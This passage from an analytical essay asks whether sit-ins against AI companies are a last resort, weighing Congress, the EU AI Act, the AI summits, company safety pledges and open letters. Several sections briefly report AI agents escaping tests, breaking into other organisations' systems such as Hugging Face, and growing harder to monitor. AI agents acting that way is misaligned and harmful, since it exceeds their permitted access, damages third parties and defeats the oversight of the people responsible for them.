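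Some of the new majority's powers do not depend on the president. From January, Democratic chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas to AI companies. Democrats and outside groups have already named the companies' disclosure of safety incidents as a subject for oversight. Investigations could produce the public evidence that supporters of stricter laws have lacked, though they do not stop a company from training a model.

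### An election won and bills untested

The sit-in at Anthropic took place 16 days after the election and 45 days before the new Congress was due to meet. If a last resort requires having tried everything else first, the sit-in was not one, because neither chamber had voted on a pause or a ban, and the members most likely to support one had not yet taken their seats.

King faced a similar objection in Birmingham. He had postponed his campaign until after the mayoral election, and when he began it just after the vote, critics asked why he had not given the new administration time to act. King replied in his letter that the new mayor was gentler than his rival but still a segregationist, and would need as much pressure as the old administration had. A blockader could likewise argue that Democrats, too, take money from technology companies and talk about keeping America ahead in AI, so they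 will do little unless someone forces them to act.

The reply is stronger for some demands than for others. The winners in 2026 included Wiener and several incoming leaders who had promised early action, so someone who wanted safety rules could not say, as King did of Birmingham's new mayor, that the people taking office opposed her aim. She had a lawful alternative with a reasonable prospect of success. Unless she expected a catastrophe before about 2028, she had good reason to wait to see what the new Congress did.

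For supporters of a pause or a ban, their bill is not a reasonable alternative merely because Congress had not voted on it. The president would almost certainly veto it, which is a good reason to think that no such law will pass before January 2029. A protester who also expects disaster before then can fairly say that federal legislation will come too late. That argument fails if the protester expects disaster later, because voters will choose a new president in November 2028, which leaves two years to persuade them.

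Congress can hold hearings as well as pass laws. Hearings can give the issue a public debate, and Markovits argues that the lack of one justifies disobedience. That argument was strong in February 2025, when no prominent politician had proposed a ban, but weaker by November 2026, when a bill was before Congress and a sympathetic majority was about to take over the committees. Sanders was expected to become chairman of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, which would allow him to call hearings on the dangers of superintelligence without approval from the president or any Republican.

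## The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted binding rules for frontier AI before any American state did. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its safety duties for developers of the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that neglect those duties and to bar their models from the European market. The Act is the strongest evidence that lawful politics can produce enforceable rules for frontier AI, because it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as European companies, and three of the EU's largest governments tried to replace the rules and failed.

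### How general-purpose models entered the law

When the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, it sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk and have to meet strict requirements. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single intended use, so the proposal set no duties for the company that builds it.

The governments of the member states, which share lawmaking with the European Parliament, took up this gap in late 2021. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, pressed them to cover what EU law now calls general-purpose models. Large technology companies wanted the duties to fall on businesses that used a model for risky purposes. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine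 obtained in 2023. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that position harder to defend, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on developers.

In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed to replace those duties with "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a national company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and arguing against the rules. The Parliament's negotiators resisted, and the agreement of 9 December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most powerful. The agreement kept the idea of a code, but as a way for companies to show that they were obeying the law.

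Campaigners therefore beat strong opposition, though they had two advantages that others may lack. ChatGPT was released halfway through the negotiations, and they could add their demand to a bill already on its way to becoming law, whereas a campaign for a pause would have to start without a bill.

### What developers must do

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because it has many users. A panel of 60 independent scientists can prompt a designation by issuing an alert, which needs only a simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

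Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks developers must address, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. European law therefore already requires companies to address loss of control, the danger that most worries the blockaders, whereas Newsom still called for more study of where AI was heading in his 2024 veto message.

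The Act states these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives the details. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

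Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. They also promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike SB 1047's ban on release, this promise covers development. But each company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it has to stop only if it concludes that its own model is too dangerous.

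The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of requirements that went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The refusals weaken the Code's authority somewhat, but a company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

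### Powers over companies and models

For the first year, nobody could enforce developers' duties under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents and test models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, whereas the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

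The Commission's strongest power is over the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found by an official evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, which gives the company a chance to bargain.

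On 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. However, the Commission has not yet shown that it would act on this threat, which would mean taking a popular American product away from European businesses and risking a dispute with Washington.

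### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office began by requesting information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the new powers took effect, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office had sent questions on security to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies. She confirmed in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* ("The European Union wants to tighten supervision of artificial intelligence") that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

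It is not quite certain that companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a false or misleading reply. These requests were probably still binding, because the separate article on general-purpose models lets the Commission require the documents.

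OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

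Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission was asking new questions because, although the companies had reported incidents, her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) ("Brussels questions OpenAI and Anthropic again over AI incidents") quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and investigations may follow. Some headlines in October had already announced an investigation, but in late November the Commission was still collecting information and had not announced a fine or taken a model off the market.

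Four months is too short to call this a failure, because a regulator must first gather evidence if its fines are to survive in court. The regulation on how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines came into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

But the AI Office is also short of staff. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Future Society, a nonprofit, and two similar groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check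 those declarations and to use every power up to removal from the market. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, joined them. These critics want stronger enforcement, and none of them is asking people to give up on this channel.

### Models that escape during testing

The summer's incidents exposed a legal problem that matters more to the blockaders than the shortage of staff. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so some lawyers argue the Act did not apply.

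Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI") quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation is plausible, but a court may have to decide whether it is right, and even if the Commission wins, it would be acting after the escape.

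People who fear superintelligence are most afraid of what happens before a product reaches customers. A model might cause a catastrophe while running on the company's own computers, or the company might use its best model, without ever selling it, to build the next one. If the lawyers are right, the Act protects Europeans much less from dangerous research than from dangerous products. The Commission has noticed the issue, and on 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement.

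### The Omnibus

While these powers were coming into effect, the EU was weakening another part of the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay to the duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but on 19 November 2025 it proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

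The Omnibus moved those duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. Frontier developers' duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity had applied since August 2025, so they stayed in place, and the Commission received its powers to enforce them on schedule.

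Industry lobbying therefore delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for frontier models. The Omnibus is a real defeat for people mainly worried about biased hiring software, and it shows that rules can still be delayed after they become law. People worried about extinction may find it mildly encouraging, because the rules that matter most to them survived a round of deregulation.

The Omnibus also banned the sale and use in the EU, from 2 December 2026, of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had begun investigating the social network X in January 2026 over such images made with its AI tool Grok, so the ban took effect within a year of that scandal. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, and people can go directly to court to enforce it, according to *EU bans non-consensual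 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

A ban on superintelligence could take the same legal form, but it would meet far more resistance. Few politicians will defend an app that undresses strangers, while many European politicians want Europe to have its own advanced models. Virkkunen has called faster work on them the most important task.

### How long it took

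| Step | Date | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Negotiators agree on duties for general-purpose models | 9 December 2023 | 962 |
| Act comes into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
| Duties on frontier developers begin | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 |
| Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 |

The process took 1,929 days, or about five years and three months, nearly three times as long as California took. Half of that time passed after the negotiators had agreed, while companies prepared and officials wrote the Code. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in 250 days, which shows that European lawmaking can be quick, although it is easier to postpone a duty that companies dislike than to impose one.

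Kaufmyn's forecast left no time to pass a law like this from scratch, but the EU had already passed the Act when Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors on 22 February 2025. The duties on frontier developers were to begin 161 days after the blockade and enforcement 526 days after it, and both dates were public. Enforcement would have come in time only for a catastrophe more than 17 months away. The experts were also still drafting the Code that month, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups, so people were arguing lawfully over how OpenAI should have to manage the risk of losing control of its models.

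### The Act and the three demands

The Act gives supporters of safety rules most of what they want. It requires testing and incident reports, gives a public authority access to the models, and allows fines large enough to matter to a rich company. It does not settle who is liable when a model causes harm, and some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding rules on this. The main uncertainty is whether the AI Office will use its powers, and campaigners can influence that by lawful means.

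The power to withdraw a model is of limited use to supporters of a pause, because it applies to one model at a time and only keeps that model from customers in Europe. The company could keep running the model at home and training its successor. The emergency power in the American FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, could halt training. A European withdrawal would still put indirect pressure on a company by reducing its revenue and possibly making investors nervous.

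The Act offers nothing to supporters of a ban on superintelligence, because it prohibits certain uses of AI but not superintelligence or attempts to build it. A company may openly pursue superintelligence as long as it manages the risks of the models the law covers. The Commission does not consider this a gap. Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, said in October 2026 that the EU was "satisfied for now" with its rules, according to LBC's *EU ‘satisfied for now’ on AI regulation, says justice commissioner*.

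### A European law and a protester in San Francisco

A Californian cannot vote in European elections, so members of the European Parliament don't need her support. If civil disobedience is an appeal to one's fellow citizens, as it was for Rawls, what Europeans have decided is little evidence of whether Americans are willing to listen. Markovits's argument is also about a political community's failure to debate an issue, and a good debate in the EU does not make up for the lack of one in the United States.

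On the "no reasonable alternative" reading, her nationality matters only if it stops her from using the channel or stops the channel from affecting the companies she is protesting against. The Act does affect them. According to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026) ("Brussels wants to control AI risks without losing ground"), Virkkunen has stressed that it covers every advanced model on the European market, whether the developer is in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco. Anthropic had received the Commission's second set of questions 13 days before protesters sat down in its doorway on 19 November 2026.

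The protester can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a confidential tool for complaints about suspected breaches and another for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Only businesses that build products on a model have the formal right to complain about its developer, so a protester's complaint would be closer to a tip. An employee with inside knowledge could contribute much more. The protester could also give money or time to an organisation that lobbies in Brussels, as the Future of Life Institute did from the United States.

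These are weak forms of influence, but a movement that cites its failures to justify a sit-in also has to count its success in Brussels. The Act already binds the company targeted by the sit-in, and a protester who wanted safety rules could have found it with a short search in February 2025.

For a protester who wants a pause or a ban, the EU's limited jurisdiction is a much bigger obstacle. McGrath pointed out that "we cannot enforce law beyond the jurisdiction of the European Union". The most the EU could do alone is close its market to any company that trains models above a certain size or tries to build superintelligence, and hope that the company values European customers more than the project. The Commission would have to propose a new law to do this. If it had done so on the day of the Anthropic sit-in, the law would have taken effect in July 2027 at the speed of the Omnibus, or in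 March 2032 at the speed of the original Act. A measure this contentious would probably take closer to the time the original Act took.

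## The AI summits and voluntary commitments

Stop AI demands a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which California, Congress and the EU could each support but none could enact alone. A ban would require an agreement between governments, and the obvious forum is the series of international AI summits that Britain began in November 2023. Each of the four summits so far has produced a non-binding declaration by governments. At the second, in Seoul, 16 companies also promised to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep within limits.

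### The four declarations

| Summit | Governments that signed the main texts | Catastrophic risk | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Named as a possibility | Study the risks together and write national policies |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 nations | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons | Develop shared risk thresholds |
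| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No clause | Cooperate on access, inclusion and trust |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first | No clause | Take part in voluntary projects |

The governments at Bletchley, including the United States and China, agreed in November 2023 that the most capable models might do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They also acknowledged that people might have trouble controlling such models, which is the blockaders' main fear. After that, nobody could fairly say that governments had refused to recognise the danger. But the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains no promise to pass a law, and its signatories agreed to consider the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation. It also gives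 no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so it supports a demand for precautions better than a demand for a ban.

The leaders' declaration in Seoul had fewer signatories, and China was not among them (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministers' statement on the second day was more useful. According to the UK government (2024), 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. A treaty against dangerous models needs a definition of a dangerous model, and agreed thresholds could have provided one, but countries had still not agreed on any when the Paris summit ended nine months later.

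France and India, co-chairs of the Paris summit, turned it towards economic opportunity and the needs of poorer countries. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained partly that the text did not adequately address national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest in the risks. But the summit closed 11 days before Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors, and a protester following it would have seen the process moving away from her concerns.

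By the New Delhi summit, safety had almost disappeared from the declaration. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and further study in its passage on security. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of a few pages. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration (Fortune, 2026), and more signatures followed. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counts 91 countries and organisations. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes the declaration as having no concrete commitments, which would make it easier to collect signatures.

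The American position was blunter than the declaration. The White House official Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an event that was partly a trade fair, where companies announced deals and made new pledges about sharing data on how people use AI and improving AI in neglected languages. At the same event, Sam Altman said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence". If he was even roughly right, the summits were focusing less on catastrophic risk just as an agreement was becoming urgent. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

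### The promise made in Seoul

The companies' pledge at Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was much more specific than anything the governments signed. The 16 original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Others joined before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to do the following:

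1. Assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and check how close its models were to them.
3. Explain which safeguards would keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. Continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them.

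In the extreme case, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot "keep risks below the thresholds". Like the later European Code of Practice, this commitment covers development as well as release. A company that kept it would have to pause on its own, even if no law or treaty required it, once it found that it was building something too dangerous.

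As with the Code, though, each company sets its own limits and judges its own models against them. It may also change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons. There is no inspector and no penalty, so a company that breaks the promise risks only its reputation.

Several supporters of the pledge saw it as a beginning. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio praised the companies for agreeing to halt models that posed extreme risks, but said the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped it would lay a foundation for national laws.

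### What the companies did next

Every signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline, while xAI released only a draft. Mistral, Zhipu and others missed the deadline. The largest American developers mostly fulfilled the part of the pledge that was easiest to check, and the companies that fell short faced no formal consequence.

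Disputes soon arose over the vaguer parts of the commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without publishing a safety report at the same time, and the parliamentarians thought it had said too little about outside testing. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside experts, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

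The wording of the commitments makes it difficult to say who was right. The companies promised "public transparency", with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information, but set no deadline for publishing safety reports. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google could publish late and say little about its testers without clearly violating either promise, though this was hardly in their spirit. The letter was a serious lawful attempt to hold Google to its word, and it brought the complaint into the press, but its signatories could not compel Google to act.

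A more important retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Seoul text lets a company revise its approach and explain why, so Anthropic could argue that it was acting within the rules. The change is much harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below the company's thresholds. Two evenly matched companies that both followed the new policy would continue development.

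A respectable argument for Anthropic's position is that if the more cautious company stops while its rival carries on, the world may get the same dangerous model slightly later from people who take less care. For the same reason, supporters of a pause cannot rely on company promises. Some companies did halt training for a time in 2026, but they chose when to stop and when to start again. An agreement that binds every competitor would remove the excuse, but companies cannot make one on behalf of governments.

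The Seoul commitments look better in retrospect to people who want safety rules, because parts of them reappeared in California's SB 53 and the European Code, which are backed by public authorities. Legislators might have written similar rules anyway, but it is easier to require companies to do something when most of them have already said they will. California's legislators left out the promise to stop, which mattered most to the blockaders.

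### Washington, Beijing and the Security Council

A handful of American companies and a few Chinese ones build nearly all the most advanced models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that the rest of the world therefore has little leverage over how they do it. Campaigners cannot secure a global ban by persuading other governments alone, but an agreement between just the United States and China would cover most of the work they fear.

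The United Nations Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but the United States and China are permanent members and can veto them, so the United Nations offers no way around those two governments. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the council about AI on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. A briefing does not commit the council to act, but it does bring the subject to the body with the most power to do so.

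Two days later Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a summit in Washington by announcing a regular dialogue on AI. Their negotiators had already discussed the subject during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November.

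The American name for these talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The White House claimed that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement calls the talks the China–US AI Dialogue. Neither statement mentions restricting superintelligence in the sense that worries Stop AI. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

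Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of the sit-in at Anthropic. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He wanted them to share good methods for testing advanced models and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he announced a narrower agreement between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch a major military action by itself.

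Neither government put this understanding into a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Chinese state media did report Xi's view that the two countries should cooperate on AI's safety risks and keep AI "under human control". The fullest account is in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). News coverage up to late November describes the presidents' meeting but no separate session of the dialogue.

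The understanding covers how armed forces use AI and would not limit what companies may build, even if both governments keep their word. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that holds this view will not easily agree to stop AI development. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and that the presidents left the dispute unresolved.

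### Failed diplomacy or an untried treaty

A reader of this record could conclude that diplomacy has failed. Governments acknowledged the danger in 2023, promised shared thresholds in 2024 and had dropped the subject from their declarations by 2025. The United States, which has the most advanced companies, says it rejects global governance, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After three years and four summits, no government has accepted a binding limit on building frontier AI.

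But none of the four summits was a treaty negotiation. Before the Seoul summit, PauseAI protested in several countries, calling on the attending governments to agree to an international pause on advanced AI. The hosts put no draft pause or ban before the delegates, so no country voted against one. The governments did not take up PauseAI's request, which is some evidence of how they would treat a treaty, but weaker evidence than a failed negotiation would be. The bill from Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, so its sponsors evidently think this work has yet to begin.

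The Council of Europe's treaty on AI weakens the claim that governments will make only voluntary commitments. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024, and both the United States and Britain signed it. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It largely leaves out research on systems not yet in use, and it is not a precedent for a ban on building a technology.

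The choice between these two interpretations depends on what one expected the summits to do. They were disappointing as a source of safety rules, since governments said they would develop thresholds and then did not agree on any. They also provide very little evidence about whether the world would accept a ban on superintelligence. Kratsios's remark is better evidence of that than all four declarations, because it shows that the American government would currently refuse, but a different administration might decide differently, as might this one after a serious accident.

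If "last resort" means having tried everything, supporters of a global ban are far from reaching it. They have a better case if it means having no reasonable alternative, because a treaty that no government has attempted may still be hopeless within the time they think they have. To judge that, they need to know roughly how long treaties take.

### How long a treaty takes

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Like a ban on superintelligence, it required rival powers to give up work that each believed might put it ahead.

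| Step | Date | Days since talks began |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States begin talks in Geneva | 31 October 1958 | 0 |
| The Soviet Union resumes testing after a voluntary pause | 1 September 1961 | 1,036 |
| Final negotiations begin in Moscow | 15 July 1963 | 1,718 |
| The three countries sign | 5 August 1963 | 1,739 |
| The treaty comes into force | 10 October 1963 | 1,805 |

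The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons at about the time their test-ban talks began, without any treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, but France had not joined it and tested its first bomb in February 1960. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, the United States followed within weeks. Company pledges have the same weakness, because each participant keeps watching the others, and companies that never made a pledge carry on as before.

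The Geneva talks were stuck for years over inspections. Atmospheric explosions can be detected from far away, but Western governments wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check for underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides, and the following summer they resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They signed it three weeks later. The two sides had spent most of the five years becoming willing to agree, and only a small part of that time working on the text.

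The agreement was fast partly because it was incomplete. All three countries went on testing underground. A treaty banning every kind of nuclear test opened for signature only in September 1996. It is still not in force 30 years later because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A limited pause in AI training might also be agreed quickly, but the permanent and complete ban that Stop AI wants looks more like the 1996 treaty.

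Inspection would probably be harder for AI than for atmospheric nuclear tests. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Governments would need access to the buildings or some way of monitoring the chips, and they would have to allow a rival the same. But very few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips those factories produce.

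Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If the United States and China opened treaty talks there and moved at the pace of the test ban, the treaty would come into force in late November 2031. That would be far too late under Kaufmyn's forecast of one to three years, but soon enough under Ellen's longer forecast. This date is optimistic, since there is no sign that either government wants such talks.

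In the United States, the president must also negotiate a treaty and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. Congress can override a veto with the same share of votes, but it cannot sign a treaty for a president who refuses. Until January 2029, a worldwide ban therefore depends on Trump changing his mind, so a treaty is no quicker than federal legislation for someone who expects a catastrophe before then.

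People who expect advanced AI to take longer have time to campaign for a treaty. Opponents of nuclear tests spent years marching and collecting signatures before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban. A few also broke the law, including a group of pacifists who were jailed in 1958 for trying to sail a small boat into the American test zone. Nobody can say how much either method contributed, but both had years to work. Some American politicians already want what Stop AI wants. After the Shenzhen meeting, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that "it can't wait until 2027".

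## Petitions, lobbying and lawful protest

Campaigners on AI risk have used open letters, lobbying and permitted marches unevenly. They have published widely signed letters since March 2023, but their marches have stayed small. The most systematic lobbying about superintelligence began only in December 2024, less than three months before Stop AI chained OpenAI's doors.

### Four open letters

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who started his own AI company that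 year. A news report from the week of the letter, copied in techyes' *Elon musk ai researchers pause research open letter*, said that pranksters had added names, including Sam Altman's, and predicted that the letter would probably change nothing. No laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It committed its signatories to nothing, which helps explain why Altman and Dario Amodei could sign it while their companies kept developing AI. Campaigners have found it more useful as evidence than as a demand. Connor Leahy, who runs the American office of the campaign group ControlAI, still cites it in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening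 Humanity* to show that the warning comes from the industry itself.

The Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories cross party lines to an unusual degree. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because developers could meet the conditions. Stop AI's demand has no such conditions,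 but the two demands would have the same effect if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe.

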